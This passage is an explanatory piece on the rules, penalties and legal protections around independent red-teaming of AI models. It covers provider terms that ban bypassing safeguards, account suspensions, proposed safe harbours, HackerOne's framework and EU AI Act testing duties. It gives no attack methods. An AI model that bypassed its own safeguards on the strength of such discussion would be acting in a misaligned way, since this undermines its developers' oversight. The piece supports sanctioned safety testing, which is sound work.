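A tester can break a provider's rules without harming anyone. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. All five banned platform abuse, and these bans often covered bypassing safeguards. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the terms would prohibit independent research on breaking guardrails, whether or not the researcher called it red-teaming. They propose a standard addition to the terms that would permit genuine research with ethical oversight.

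The usual penalty is losing an account. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. In the same period it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of the number of appeals. The overturned bans show that wrongful bans happen, but the figures cover every kind of violation, so it's unclear how many of the banned users were testing safeguards. A researcher who loses an account may also have to stop unrelated work.

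Longpre and colleagues reported that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Based on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, they also reported that some researchers chose milder attacks to avoid trouble, or shared their findings only with close contacts.

They proposed a legal safe harbour, under which companies would promise not to sue people who tested in good faith and followed a disclosure policy. They also proposed a technical safe harbour, which would protect those people's accounts from suspension. To stop criminals from calling themselves researchers, companies could let universities or nonprofits decide who qualified, or offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. According to Stanford HAI, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024.

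Progress since then has been partial. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties, announced a safe harbour for good-faith AI research. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if someone else does. The scheme is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment. Even with a promise not to sue, an automated system could still suspend a tester's account.

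American law only partly protects good-faith AI researchers. In 2022 the Department of Justice said it would stop prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. A test for biased or toxic answers, for instance, may not count as security research. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says that the Copyright Office and the Department of Justice have acknowledged the gap, but that good-faith AI research still has no clear legal safe harbour.

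Testers can reduce these risks by getting written permission from the provider, or by running an open-weight model on their own hardware after checking its licence. A company's permission to test its chatbot may not be enough if another company hosts the underlying model, because the host's terms still apply.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (broadly, the most capable ones) to conduct and document adversarial testing. Outside the EU, developers' commitments to test have been largely voluntary. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published policies on evaluating and reducing severe risks.

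The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, from July 2025, gives more detail, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories are generally expected to use independent evaluators as well as their own staff, and not to sue those evaluators over testing that follows the rules. This protection resembles the legal half of the proposal from Longpre and colleagues, but it covers only evaluators the company has given access to. The Act requires the developer to test the model but doesn't give anyone else permission to jailbreak it.
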